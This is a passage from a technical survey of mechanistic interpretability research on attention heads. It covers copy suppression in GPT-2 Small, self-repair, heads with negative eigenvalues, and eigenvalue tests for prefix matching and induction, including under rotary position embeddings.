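The share rose to 61% after McDougall and colleagues made two changes. They let the query use the unembedding vectors of related words, and they fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 numbers in all. They evaluated the result on text they had not used for fitting. Of 6,000 predictions, 57 still differed substantially from the original model's, and in 39 of these the head attended most to a capitalized word. The researchers think the head is still suppressing copies in such cases, but that their method fails to detect the prediction. This is plausible, since names are often split into several tokens, but it leaves the query side of the mechanism much less certain than the output side.

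### When the context contains a false statement

Independent evidence about the two heads comes from a task in which copying gives the wrong answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 Small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They chose facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. With it, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one 96% of the time.

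The heads that favored "Google" included L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the same three that copy names. L10H7 and L11H10 supplied 33% and 37% of the total effect against this false answer. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit more than any other head did, but did not raise the logit of "Apple". Ablating both heads reduced the share of prompts with the true answer from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Ortu and colleagues also multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, and the model then favored the true answer over the false one in about half of the prompts. The heads penalize the repeated word rather than storing or retrieving facts, and this helps "Apple" because other parts of the model already favor it. If the statement in the context were true, the same change should hurt the right answer. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the analysis and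 likewise found that the heads favoring the true answer work by lowering the logit of the false one.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies a different tool, the singular value decomposition of W_OV, to heads such as these. It converts the singular vectors on one side into tokens, which can suggest what a head encodes most but not whether the head copies or suppresses those tokens. Reversing the sign of W_OV turns a copying head into a suppression head and reverses the signs of the eigenvalues, but the singular values don't change and the singular vectors on that side can stay the same.

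### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain self-repair, in which later heads compensate when researchers ablate the three name movers. Without the name movers, the model predicts the right name less strongly, so L10H7 attends to that name less and suppresses it less.

McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's direct effect on the gap before and after ablating name movers. They calculated a component's share of the self-repair by dividing the change in its effect by the total change across all later components. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. To check the cause, they replaced only the input that these two heads receive from the name movers with the input from a sentence with other names. L10H7 had attended clearly more to the right name before the replacement, but afterward its attention to the two names differed by just 0.08 on average. For L11H10 the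 difference was 0.0006.

Most of the remaining self-repair comes from the backup name movers. Unlike L10H7, they copy names, and they attend less to a name that the name movers have already predicted. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues measured this difference in the weights. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, they calculated how strongly copying a name draws the later head's attention to the same name, and ranked the result among 141 names. The median rank was 1 for L10H7 and L11H10, and between 136 and 141 for the backup heads L10H2, L10H10 and L11H2.

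L11H10 compensates for L10H7 in the same way. If L10H7 fails to suppress a token, the prediction remains in the residual stream and L11H10 suppresses it one layer later. Ablating L10H7 alone therefore tends to understate its effect. The 0.0016 rise in loss from cutting L10H7's indirect effects also comes partly from this link, since the rise was only 0.0008 when McDougall and colleagues left the connection to L11H10 intact. With the connection cut, L11H10's input did not reflect L10H7's suppression of the token, so both heads probably suppressed it.

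The 39% figure applies to one task in one model, and it is only partly clear how the heads detect the missing prediction. As with attention in general, the name's unembedding vector accounts for some of the signal from the name movers to the suppression heads. Removing that direction from the signal usually made little difference to the backup heads.

### Why such heads might form

Most attention heads make GPT-2 Small's predictions more concentrated. L10H7 makes them less concentrated, more strongly than any other head, though L11H10 and L8H10 also stand out for this effect. This could improve calibration. In a well-calibrated model, tokens predicted with 30% probability are correct 30% of the time. McDougall and colleagues scored overconfidence on a scale where 0 means perfect calibration and 1 means complete certainty in every prediction. By this measure, L10H7 reduces the model's overconfidence,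 while most other heads increase it.

The size of the effect is unclear because both versions of the paper report that removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident. This is contradictory, because if the head reduces overconfidence, removing it should make the model more overconfident.

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why suppression heads form, all of which they consider speculative. The first, similar to a suggestion by Wang and colleagues, is that the heads form to reduce overconfidence. Raising a prediction from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by about 0.1 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, and the other tokens keep their relative shares, the loss rises by 2.3. A head that restrains very confident predictions could therefore lower the average loss. The calibration results fit this theory, but better calibration could also be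 a side effect of suppressing bad copies.

The second theory is that the heads correct crude copying by earlier layers. Most content words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and a later head could then learn to remove the worst of these predictions. "All's fair in love and" is an example of the behavior, although it doesn't show whether copying or suppression came first. If this theory is right, suppression heads should form at about the time other heads start copying. One could test this on saved checkpoints from a model's training.

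The third theory is that suppression heads may form to cancel an effect of sharing the embedding and unembedding weights. Sharing gives W_U W_E a large diagonal, so the direct path through the model predicts that the current token will immediately repeat. If so, suppression heads should mostly attend to the current token early in training. The strongest suppression heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in models with shared weights, which supports the theory. But weaker ones occur in the Pythia models, which have separate weights, so sharing can't be necessary for suppression heads to form.

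The exceptions for function words don't help to choose among the theories. One " of" is weak evidence that another will follow, so the head has little crude copying to correct. The token's short unembedding vector also makes overconfident predictions and immediate repetition less of a problem. McDougall and colleagues add that a head's current use may differ from the reason it formed. For example, L10H7 could have started suppressing related words after it was already suppressing exact copies.

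## Other heads with negative eigenvalues

A head with a negative eigenvalue reads a direction in the residual stream and writes its opposite. In L10H7, this lowers the logits of tokens that the model is about to repeat. Heads with other functions can also have negative eigenvalues, because eigenvalues describe only the OV circuit. They don't depend on where the head attends, what earlier layers have predicted, or whether the head's output affects the logits directly. Such a head could be erasing information, correcting an estimate, or suppressing a token that no earlier layer has predicted.

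### Deleting information

Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV and attend mainly to the present token. They suggest that these heads may delete information. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so they can remove something only by adding its negative. Space in the stream is also scarce. By their count, the neurons writing to the stream before layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

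Suppose a head gives a share a of its attention to its own position, and the residual stream vector there has a part along an eigenvector of W_OV with eigenvalue λ. Leaving aside layer normalisation and the other positions, the head multiplies that part by

1 + aλ

If a head attends only to its own position, an eigenvalue of −1 erases the part of the residual stream along the corresponding eigenvector, −0.5 halves it and −2 reverses its sign. Layer normalisation divides the stream vector by its standard deviation before the head reads it, so if the standard deviation is 5, erasing that part takes an eigenvalue of −5. In GPT-2 Small, a single head can erase at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions.

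When L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", it changes the vector at "and" and leaves the vector at "love" unchanged, so copy suppression does not erase anything in this sense.

The full OV circuit can help identify a deleting head. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a small share of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest for layers to pass information to one another. A head that clears those other dimensions has negative eigenvalues in W_OV but hardly changes any logit directly. This shows in the size of the full circuit's diagonal entries, but not in its eigenvalue copying score, which ignores scale.

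A head that erases the current token's embedding is harder to classify. In a model that shares its embedding and unembedding weights, erasing the embedding also makes the model less likely to repeat the token immediately, so deletion and suppression are the same operation.

Elhage and colleagues suggest only that heads might delete information, and add that some may do so only in certain cases. One could test a candidate head on real text by measuring the relevant part of the residual stream just before and after the head. A deleting head should shrink that part towards zero.

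### Anti-induction

An anti-induction head attends like an induction head but lowers the logit of the token it attends to. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, the head attends to "Obama" and makes it less likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues found such heads in large models and called them "anti-copying prefix search" heads.

McDougall and colleagues suspected that these were copy suppression heads seen on unusual text. They scored each head in several GPT-2 and Pythia models for anti-induction, using repeated sequences of random tokens, and for copy suppression, using how much the head lowered the model's prediction of the right name in the sentences about two people. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores correlated strongly, and L10H7 scored highest on both. They don't state a correlation coefficient, and the comparison leaves out any heads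 that do only one of the two things.

Copy suppression would explain the correlation. On a repeated random sequence, induction heads predict the next token of the repetition. A head that suppresses predicted tokens then attends to that token and lowers its logit, without having to match prefixes itself.

The sentences about names support this explanation. One begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The final "to" also appears earlier, followed by "the", so a head that matched prefixes would attend to "the". A head that suppresses "John" here must find it in some other way.

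A head that does its own prefix matching could also have a negative OV circuit, and its eigenvalues might look just like those of L10H7. Removing the output of the induction heads should distinguish the two cases. The attention of a copy suppression head should fall, because the prediction it responds to is gone, while a head that matches prefixes by itself should attend as before.

Some later papers use "anti-induction" for a different pattern. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* applies it to backward copying, in which a span such as A B C D E continues with E D C B A. A head that helped produce this continuation would raise logits rather than lower them. The study added such spans to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, but the models' anti-induction scores stayed near zero. This is evidence that the models did not learn to copy backwards, but it doesn't show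 whether they contain suppression heads.

### Subtracting similar vectors

Negative copying can also be a step in a calculation. Bhargav and Gu trained a three-layer model to continue sequences of vectors in which each vector is c times the previous one plus a fixed vector d. This model has no tokens to suppress. In the last layer, all eight heads have a QK circuit that resembles the identity matrix and an OV circuit that resembles the negative identity. Each head therefore attends to positions whose vectors are similar to the current one and subtracts those vectors.

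Bhargav and Gu computed the eigenvalue copying score of every head and concluded that the last-layer heads are negative copying heads. They plot the scores but don't state their values. The heads' direct contributions agree with this, since the first layer's output points towards the correct next vector and the last layer's points away from it.

They conjecture that the first layer makes a rough estimate that is too large, and that the last layer reduces it. The first layer adds about 2.3 times the previous vector to the current one. If c is −1 and d is zero, the sequence alternates between v and −v. At a position holding v, the previous vector is −v, so the first layer produces

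v − 2.3v = −1.3v

The correct answer is −v, so the estimate has the right direction but is 30% too long. Every second position holds the same estimate. The last layer can correct the length by attending to those positions and subtracting a little under a quarter of the estimate they hold. On alternating sequences, the heads do attend to every second position.

The conjecture doesn't cover every sequence the model handles. When d is zero, the first layer's estimate is (c + 2.3) times the previous vector, while the correct answer is c² times that vector. For c below about −1.1, the estimate points the right way but is too short, and subtracting similar vectors would not lengthen it. The training data included values of c down to −2, so other parts of the model must contribute. The MLPs are one candidate, since Bhargav and Gu found that the MLPs push in the right direction near the end of the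 sequence.

To test the attention part of their explanation, Bhargav and Gu replaced the QK circuits of five last-layer heads with random low-rank approximations of the identity. The model's mean squared error stayed at 0.0001, which fits the idea that the heads only need to detect similarity. But the error would also stay the same if these heads' attention hardly mattered, so a control with unrelated QK circuits would make the result more convincing.

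### Suppression alongside copying

In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 suppresses the predictions of earlier heads. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found a suppressing head with no heads before it. They trained a transformer with one attention layer, two heads and no MLP to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. A sorting head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copies it.

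The second head's behavior depended on the spacing of numbers in the training lists. When neighboring numbers in the sorted lists were 4.7 apart on average, the two heads divided the numbers between them, and each copied its own ranges. When the average gap was 2.2, one head's ranges shrank during training until its full OV circuit developed a negative diagonal across all the numbers. The other head then copied every number. Models with three or four heads also developed a suppressing head, even on the lists with wider gaps.

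Urdshals and Urdshals call this copy suppression because both heads attend to similar tokens and one counteracts the other. But heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the suppressing head does not receive the copying head's output, and no earlier layer has made a prediction for it to suppress. The suppressing head lowers the logits of numbers while the copying head raises them, which differs from the three-step mechanism in L10H7.

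The suppressing head also differs from L10H7 in its effect on the model. It makes its model slightly more confident, whereas L10H7 makes GPT-2 Small less confident. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left the accuracy unchanged, raised the loss slightly, and raised the entropy of the predictions, meaning that they became less concentrated. To have these effects, the head's output must favor the right number over its competitors more than its average output does. The negative diagonal alone doesn't explain how, because it covers only the effect of each attended number on itself.

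Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction lowers the loss. The sorting model is nearly always right, so it gains from more confidence, while GPT-2 Small is often wrong and gains from less. This is plausible, but two very different models are weak evidence for a general rule. A simpler difference between the two mechanisms is that removing the name movers in GPT-2 Small changes where L10H7 attends. In the sorting model, both heads compute their attention from the same unmodified input, so removing the copying head cannot change where the suppressing head attends at that position.

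### Suppression heads in other language models

The evidence outside GPT-2 Small is broad but not detailed. McDougall and colleagues repeated their QK test for attention to predicted tokens on every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that pushed the model's prediction furthest away from the correct name in the sentences about two people. Because the test measures only attention but found heads known for their effect on the output, the result suggests that attending to a predicted token and suppressing it occur together in this model as well.

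The Pythia models have weaker copy suppression, but they were trained without dropout, so suppression heads can form without it. In one of the GPT-2 Small models that Stanford trained, a head suppressed the right name less once the name movers were removed, as L10H7 does. But it attended equally to the right name and to the second mention of the wrong one, so it does not behave exactly like L10H7.

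The evidence for Llama models is a remark in a blog post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, where McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that they kept finding heads whose W_OV had generally negative eigenvalues. They don't name the heads or give scores. Since W_OV leaves out the embedding and unembedding, these could be suppression heads, deleting heads or something else. When they projected heads' outputs onto the unembedding vectors, they found no other head as clean as L10H7. They conclude that copy suppressors in larger models seem to use more than the unembedding directions. If that is right, the full OV circuit would capture only part of what these heads do.

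Studies from 2025 and 2026 have identified more suppressing heads by running models than by examining weights. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked for them in three Pythia models, using sentences in which one name appears twice and the other, the right answer, appears once. They replaced each head's output with its average and chose the head whose replacement most reduced the gap between the right name's logit and the repeated name's:

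| Model | Head | Attention to the repeated name's second mention | Output along the repeated name's logit direction | Fall in the gap when replaced | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 | 99% |

All three heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit. This helps the model, unlike L10H7, which suppresses the right name in such sentences. The difference is partly due to how Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads. Replacing a head that suppresses the right name would widen the gap, so their search would have excluded it. The figures also don't show whether the three heads respond to a name because it is predicted or because it is repeated, since the repeated name could be both.

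Dahiya and Blondin used saved checkpoints to trace these heads back through training. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia 160M scored the wrong name above the correct one in about two thirds of sentences. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages from other sentences improved the gap by 0.80. L8H9's attention to the second mention rose from less than 1% at that point to 85% a thousand steps later, by which time the model had begun to recover.

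They also moved the suppressing head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. In Pythia 160M, this raised the average gap from −0.75 to 0.85 and accuracy from 32% to 69%. The early model therefore already supplied much of the input the head needs but lacked the head's final weights. The transplant closed 35% of the distance to the final gap in Pythia 160M, 68% in Pythia 410M, and 41% in Pythia 1B.

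McDougall and colleagues proposed that suppression heads might form to correct crude copying by other heads. In these results, copying came first and did harm until suppression developed. In two GPT-2 models that Stanford trained, the heads that later suppressed tokens likewise had almost no effect early on, although a different head did this in each model. This order fits the theory but does not prove it. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also determine the order, and that finding out would require changing how copying develops and observing the effect on suppression.

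In larger models, suppression seems to be spread over more heads. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several right answers, such as the cities of a country, where a model must avoid repeating itself. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attention to the answers already given lowers their logits in the later layers. Across the models and datasets in the study, most heads both promoted and suppressed tokens moderately. A search for heads with strongly negative scores could miss much of this suppression, because a head that does both may have eigenvalues of either sign.

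*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that heads in larger models are more specialised by subject. Some heads favor true answers over false statements in the context. The paper confirms a prediction that strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts, as one would expect if they penalise copying in general.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Gemma 3-12B-IT that help shift the model away from its original answer when a prompt is negated. Restoring the five heads' outputs to their values without the negation moved the model 21.4% of the way back towards its original preference, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. Restoring only the part of L31H13's output that came from the answer tokens made the original answer about 14% more likely. The contrast was weaker in the smaller Gemma 3-4B-IT, where restoring the identified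 heads moved the model 29.5% of the way back, compared with 12.0% for random sets.

These heads need not have negative eigenvalues. A copying head that attends less to the original answer after a negation would also make that answer less likely, and restoring its output would bring the answer back. Telling this apart from suppression requires checking the sign of what the head writes, as well as how the negation changes it.

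### A decision procedure

Three checks separate most of these cases. They apply to any head whose W_OV or full OV circuit has mostly negative eigenvalues.

1. **Where does the head attend on ordinary text?** If it attends mainly to its own position, it may be deleting information. If it attends to earlier tokens, compare them with the model's predictions just before the head. Attention to predicted tokens suggests copy suppression, particularly if it falls when earlier copying heads are removed. Attention that stays the same suggests prefix matching or a response to similar vectors.
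2. **Is the diagonal of the full OV circuit negative?** The entries should be low compared with the rest of their columns for most tokens, or at least for the tokens the head attends to. If only W_OV has negative eigenvalues, the head is reversing something other than the identity of tokens.
3. **Is its direct effect on the logits large?** A suppression head should clearly lower the logit of the token it attends to in real text. If the direct effect is small but removing the head still changes the predictions, later layers are using its output or depend on what it clears away. A head that attends to its own position and strongly lowers the current token's logit is preventing immediate repetition, whether or not it also deletes information.

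## Eigenvalue tests for prefix matching in QK circuits

An induction head has to attend to the right token as well as copy it. The eigenvalue test extends to attention because we can also write the QK circuit as a matrix with one row and one column per token.

For a head in the first layer, and leaving position aside, the residual stream at each position is just the token's embedding. The attention score, before scaling, is then an entry of

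C = W_E^T W_QK W_E

where the current token determines the row and the attended token determines the column. The diagonal entries are the scores that tokens give to copies of themselves. By the trace identity, a positive sum of eigenvalues means that these scores are positive on average. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue represents a weighted set of tokens that attend to the same set, such as the spellings of one word. The 64-by-64 shortcut still works, with W_K W_E W_E^T W_Q^T as the small matrix. As with copying, individual tokens can be exceptions.

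Duplicate token heads should pass this test, since they attend to earlier copies of the current token. Wang and colleagues wanted to check this for the duplicate token heads they found in GPT-2 Small but ran out of time. McDougall and colleagues' control for L10H7 later supported the prediction for one of those heads, L3H0. Li measured what share of the total magnitude of W_QK's eigenvalues came from positive ones in all 144 heads. This share had a correlation of 0.59 with how strongly a head attends to duplicates.

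### The prefix-matching term

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" should attend to "sat". The embedding of "sat" contains nothing about the "cat" before it, so an earlier head has to supply that information. A previous-token head does this by attending from each position to the one before and writing a version of the token there into the residual stream.

Let P be the W_OV of the previous-token head, and suppose it puts all its attention on the previous token. Ignoring other heads, the residual stream at position j is then

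x_j = W_E t_j + P W_E t_(j−1)

The induction head's score for attending from position i to position j is x_i^T W_QK x_j. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

| Matrix | Tokens it compares |
|---|---|
| W_E^T W_QK W_E | current token and attended token |
| W_E^T W_QK P W_E | current token and the token before the attended one |
| W_E^T P^T W_QK W_E | token before the current one and attended token |
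| W_E^T P^T W_QK P W_E | the tokens before each of the two |

The matrix in the second row is the K-composition term, because the previous-token head's output enters through the key. When the current token is "cat", the matrix's diagonal entry for "cat" is the amount it adds to the attention score of any token that follows an earlier "cat". If the matrix's eigenvalues have a positive sum, the head on average prefers positions where the preceding token equals the current one, which is prefix matching.

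We need the whole product because the previous-token head may write its copy in new directions. Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions, with "cat" and "dog" along the first two. The previous-token head copies "cat" to the third dimension and "dog" to the fourth. The induction head's W_QK compares the first dimension of the query side with the third of the key side, and the second with the fourth. Then all the eigenvalues of W_QK and all the entries of W_E^T W_QK W_E are zero. But the K-composition term is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are both 1, so the head matches prefixes perfectly.

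*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes induction the same way, with the previous-token head remapping each token's embedding to a second vector. Scherlis found this arrangement in trained two-layer models. Induction heads can also be more complicated. In some two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads can match more than one token.

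### The two-layer result and the charge of circularity

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer model without MLPs. They plotted each head by how positive the eigenvalues were for its OV circuit and for its K-composition term. All the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both were positive. The same heads attended to the right places in random sequences repeated three times.

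The researchers had selected these heads because they had more K-composition than chance would produce, and the plot uses the K-composition term again, so one could object that this is circular. They reply that a large term need not be positive, and that the selection gave no reason to expect the OV circuits to be positive either.

This reply is convincing because they measured composition with the Frobenius norm. Reversing the sign of W_QK would leave that norm unchanged but make every positive eigenvalue negative. The bug in their library does bring the selection closer to the test, because the library took the norm of a small matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_QK W_OV, but reversing the sign would leave this norm unchanged too.

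### Comparing the weights with behavior

Olsson and colleagues compared the K-composition term with how heads behave. Their prefix-matching evaluator uses 25 random tokens, like their copying evaluator, but repeats the sequence four times after a start-of-text token. The score is the head's average attention from each token to the matching positions in earlier repeats.

Anyone rebuilding the evaluator should check two details. Olsson and colleagues describe the matching positions as those that preceded earlier copies of the token, but an induction head attends to the positions that followed them. If the average covers every matching pair of positions, a perfect head scores only about 0.5, because in later repeats it divides its attention among two or three matches.

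Their measure based on weights works as follows:

1. For every head in earlier layers, measure its average attention to the previous token on a sample text.
2. For each of these heads, compute W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E, with W_QK from the head being tested and W_OV from the earlier head.
3. Add up the matrices, weighting each by the attention measured in step 1.
4. Take the trace of the result.

Olsson and colleagues report that this trace "correlates well" with the evaluator in small attention-only models, but they give no correlation coefficient. Unlike the eigenvalue copying score, the trace depends on the size of the weights. Its curve bends visibly at about 5 billion training tokens, when the researchers changed the weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training.

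The trace also covers only paths from the embeddings through a single earlier head. Researchers therefore usually measure prefix matching from a head's behavior, even when they use eigenvalues to measure copying. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) combines an attention score for matching with the eigenvalue score for copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used a prefix-matching score to follow induction heads through the training of small Pythia models. Removing the most influential training samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, while removing random samples had little effect.

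A simpler test uses the eigenvalues of W_QK alone. In GPT-2 Small, Li found that the positive share of these eigenvalues correlated at 0.57 with induction and −0.63 with attention to the previous token. It did not correlate significantly with copying, as expected if the QK and OV circuits do separate jobs. The positive share correlated at 0.96 with a measure of how much the diagonal dominates the token-to-token matrix.

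The result for induction is surprising because W_QK has only zero eigenvalues in the four-dimensional example. GPT-2's previous-token heads may write partly in the directions that already represent the current token, or its induction heads may also attend to duplicates. Either way, W_QK alone is useful as a first screen in this model, but it can't replace the K-composition term.

### Why QK eigenvalues are less stable

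W_OV maps one vector to another, while W_QK is a bilinear form, which maps a pair of vectors to a number. The eigenvalues of a bilinear form depend more on the choice of coordinates than those of a map like W_OV.

Suppose we describe the residual stream in new coordinates x′, with x = Rx′. W_OV becomes R^(−1) W_OV R, which has the same eigenvalues. W_QK becomes R^T W_QK R, which is guaranteed to have the same eigenvalues only if R is a rotation or reflection. For example, let W_QK have 1 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvalue score is −1/3. If x′ measures the first dimension in units twice as large, the diagonal becomes 4 and −2, and the eigenvalue score becomes 1/3, even though every attention score stays the same.

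In this example, the matrix still has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. By Sylvester's law of inertia, an invertible change of coordinates can alter the sizes of a symmetric form's eigenvalues but not how many are positive, negative or zero. However, W_QK is rarely symmetric, and without symmetry the signs can change too. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (−3, −2) has two eigenvalues with negative real parts, and the same change of units makes both real parts positive.

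The token-to-token matrices avoid this problem because W_E changes along with W_QK and the two changes cancel. When reporting eigenvalues for W_QK alone, it is important to state whether the layer normalisation weights have been folded in, because folding rescales the dimensions in just this way.

Counting the signs of the symmetric part's eigenvalues doesn't help either, because the counts are the same for practically every head. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, proved that for a head of width 64, the symmetric part of W_QK has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. The only condition is that the query and key matrices together read 128 independent directions. To see why, let q and k be the query and key that a head computes from the same vector x. Then

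x^T W_QK x = q · k = (|q + k|² − |q − k|²) / 4

The first squared length gives 64 positive directions and the second gives 64 negative ones. O'Desky found equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues in all 9,512 heads of 14 language models, but their sizes vary. In GPT-2 Small, the positive eigenvalues dominate in 37% of heads, the negative ones in 29%, and the two roughly balance in the rest.

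Softmax also ignores any constant added to all of a token's attention scores, so we can add a constant to any row of C without affecting the head. This can change the eigenvalue score. If C is the identity on "cat" and "dog", its eigenvalue score is 1. Subtracting 3 from every entry gives the rows (−2, −3) and (−3, −2), with eigenvalues −5 and 1 and a score of −0.67. Subtracting each row's mean fixes this, much as subtracting each column's mean does for the full OV circuit.

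Rows can still differ in size after centering. A token whose row has larger differences between its entries attends more sharply and counts for more in the trace. Elhage and colleagues note that there is no clearly right way to normalise scores across different queries.

### L1H5: related words but not the same word

L1H5 in GPT-2 Small attends from a word to related words, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", or from "red" to "green" and "blue". It does not attend to other copies of the same word or to variants such as "RED". If the context contains no related word, it attends to the start of the text. Averaging out the position embeddings or the first attention layer hardly changes this behavior, so it depends almost entirely on the token embedding and the first MLP.

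The symmetric part of W_QK reproduces the pattern by itself. If its eigenvectors are p_k and its eigenvalues are λ_k, the score that a token with vector x gives to a copy of itself is

Σ_k λ_k (p_k · x)²

The squares can't be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower this score. But they need not lower the score between two different words.

For example, suppose "cat", "dog" and "horse" share one direction that represents animals, and each also has a direction of its own. Let all these directions be at right angles and have length 1. If the shared direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and the individual ones have −2, "cat" gives "dog" a score of 1. It gives another "cat" 1 − 2 = −1, and an unrelated word 0. On these three tokens, C has the rows

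(−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1)

with eigenvalues 1, −2 and −2, so the score is −0.6. The positive eigenvalue belongs to (1, 1, 1), the animals as a group. The negative ones belong to contrasts between animals, such as "cat" minus "dog".

Setting the negative eigenvalues in L1H5's symmetric part to zero raises tokens' scores for copies of themselves and keeps related words grouped together. This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence that L1H5 is special. In any head, the same change cannot lower a token's score for itself, because it removes negative terms from the sum.

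Of the 64 largest eigenvalues by absolute value in L1H5's symmetric part, 33 are negative. O'Desky shows that having half of each sign is normal, so L1H5 must differ from other heads in the size of its negative eigenvalues and in how closely individual words line up with the corresponding eigenvectors.

### The two-head model of names

Adhikari computed QK eigenvalues for the two-head model that completes "John Mary John" with "Mary". The model has one layer and no MLP, so C exactly describes how token identity affects attention.

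| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Largest negative QK eigenvalue | about −5.2 | about −17.5 |
| Other QK eigenvalues | a complex pair, about 2.3 ± 1.6i | complex, with an amplifying effect |
| QK score | −0.06 | −0.65 |
| OV eigenvalues | copying, without rotation or reversal | half positive, half complex with negative real parts |

Adhikari interprets the negative QK eigenvalues as moderate suppression of attention in the first head and strong suppression in the second. In the first head, the complex pair almost cancels the negative eigenvalue. This head attends to the first two names by position, and its attention looks the same when all the names share one averaged embedding.

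The interpretation is less secure for the second head. The model answers at a separator token after the names, so the query always comes from that token and only the separator's row of C affects the answer. If all the other rows were zero, C would have a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to the separator's score for itself. A large negative eigenvalue could therefore mean only that the separator attends weakly to itself. It need not mean that names attend weakly to copies of themselves, as words do in L1H5.

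The fixed query also limits what the second head can do. In a one-layer model with a fixed query, a name's score depends only on the name and its position. The ratio of attention on the first name to attention on the second must therefore be the same in "John Mary John" as in "John Mary Mary", although the right answer differs. This conflicts with Adhikari's description of the head as attending to the last name and to whichever of the first two isn't repeated.

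The model can still solve the task by subtraction, with the second head lowering the logit of the last name. That head's OV eigenvalues are consistent with this, and so is the fact that it attends mainly to the last name when all the names share one embedding. Position is important in either account, because a model trained without position embeddings reached only about 70% accuracy.

### Induction by position

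The prefix-matching term can miss an induction head that works with positions instead of tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that models can use this method if they add position embeddings to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does.

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an earlier head can attend from the second "cat" to the first and copy its position, 2, into the current vector. The induction head uses this position in its query to attend to the next one, position 3, which holds "sat". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the query. If the position embeddings are sinusoidal, W_QK can easily shift the position by one, because the shift is a rotation.

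This method never compares the token before "sat" with the current token, so W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E could be zero for a head that performs induction perfectly. Replacing tokens with positions in the matrix wouldn't fix the test by itself, because position 2 has to match position 3, which would put the large entries one step away from the diagonal. If the last position wraps around to the first, the eigenvalues of this shift are spread evenly around a circle and add up to zero. One would have to undo the shift before computing the eigenvalues.

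GPT-2 Small appears to use K-composition at least in part. For each of the induction heads L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9, Li ranked all earlier heads by how strongly their output feeds into the induction head's keys. The previous-token head L4H11 ranked first each time, among 60 earlier heads for L5H1 and L5H5 and 72 for L6H9.

L5H1 also depends on the antisymmetric part of its W_QK, which adds nothing to the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. When Li removed this part, the model's loss on an induction task rose from 0.21 to 1.77. The same change to L5H5 or L6H9 raised the loss by only about 0.03, and none of the spectral measures Li tried predicted which heads would be affected.

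### Rotary position embeddings

Many newer models, including the Llama and Pythia families, use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). They split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on the distance Δ between them, through the matrix

W_Q^T R(Δ) W_K

where R(Δ) rotates each pair by Δ times that pair's own frequency. W_QK is the special case Δ = 0, in which a token attends to its own position. An induction head never finds its match there.

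The difference can reverse the result of the test. Suppose W_QK is the identity within a pair that turns by 1 radian per token, so both eigenvalues are 1. At a distance of 3 tokens, the eigenvalues become cos 3 ± i sin 3, whose real parts are about −0.99, so a match lowers the score. If the pair instead turns by 0.0001 radians per token, the real parts are still about 0.995 at a distance of 1,000 tokens. A better test would put R(Δ) between W_Q^T and W_K in the prefix-matching term and compute the eigenvalues at several distances.

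W_QK also doesn't always show how a previous-token head works. Each pair's contribution to the score has a cosine part and a sine part, and the sine part is zero at Δ = 0, so W_QK doesn't contain it. Li removed the sine part from L5H2, a previous-token head in Pythia 410M. W_QK stayed the same, but the model's loss on an induction task rose from 0.52 to 2.24. The corresponding change to one head in Llama-3-8B raised the loss from 0.30 to 0.91.

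Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, turns the dependence on distance into a measure. The quantity ρ compares the change that rotation makes to a head's matrix with the matrix itself:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Q^T (R(Δ) − I) W_K‖² / ‖W_Q^T W_K‖²

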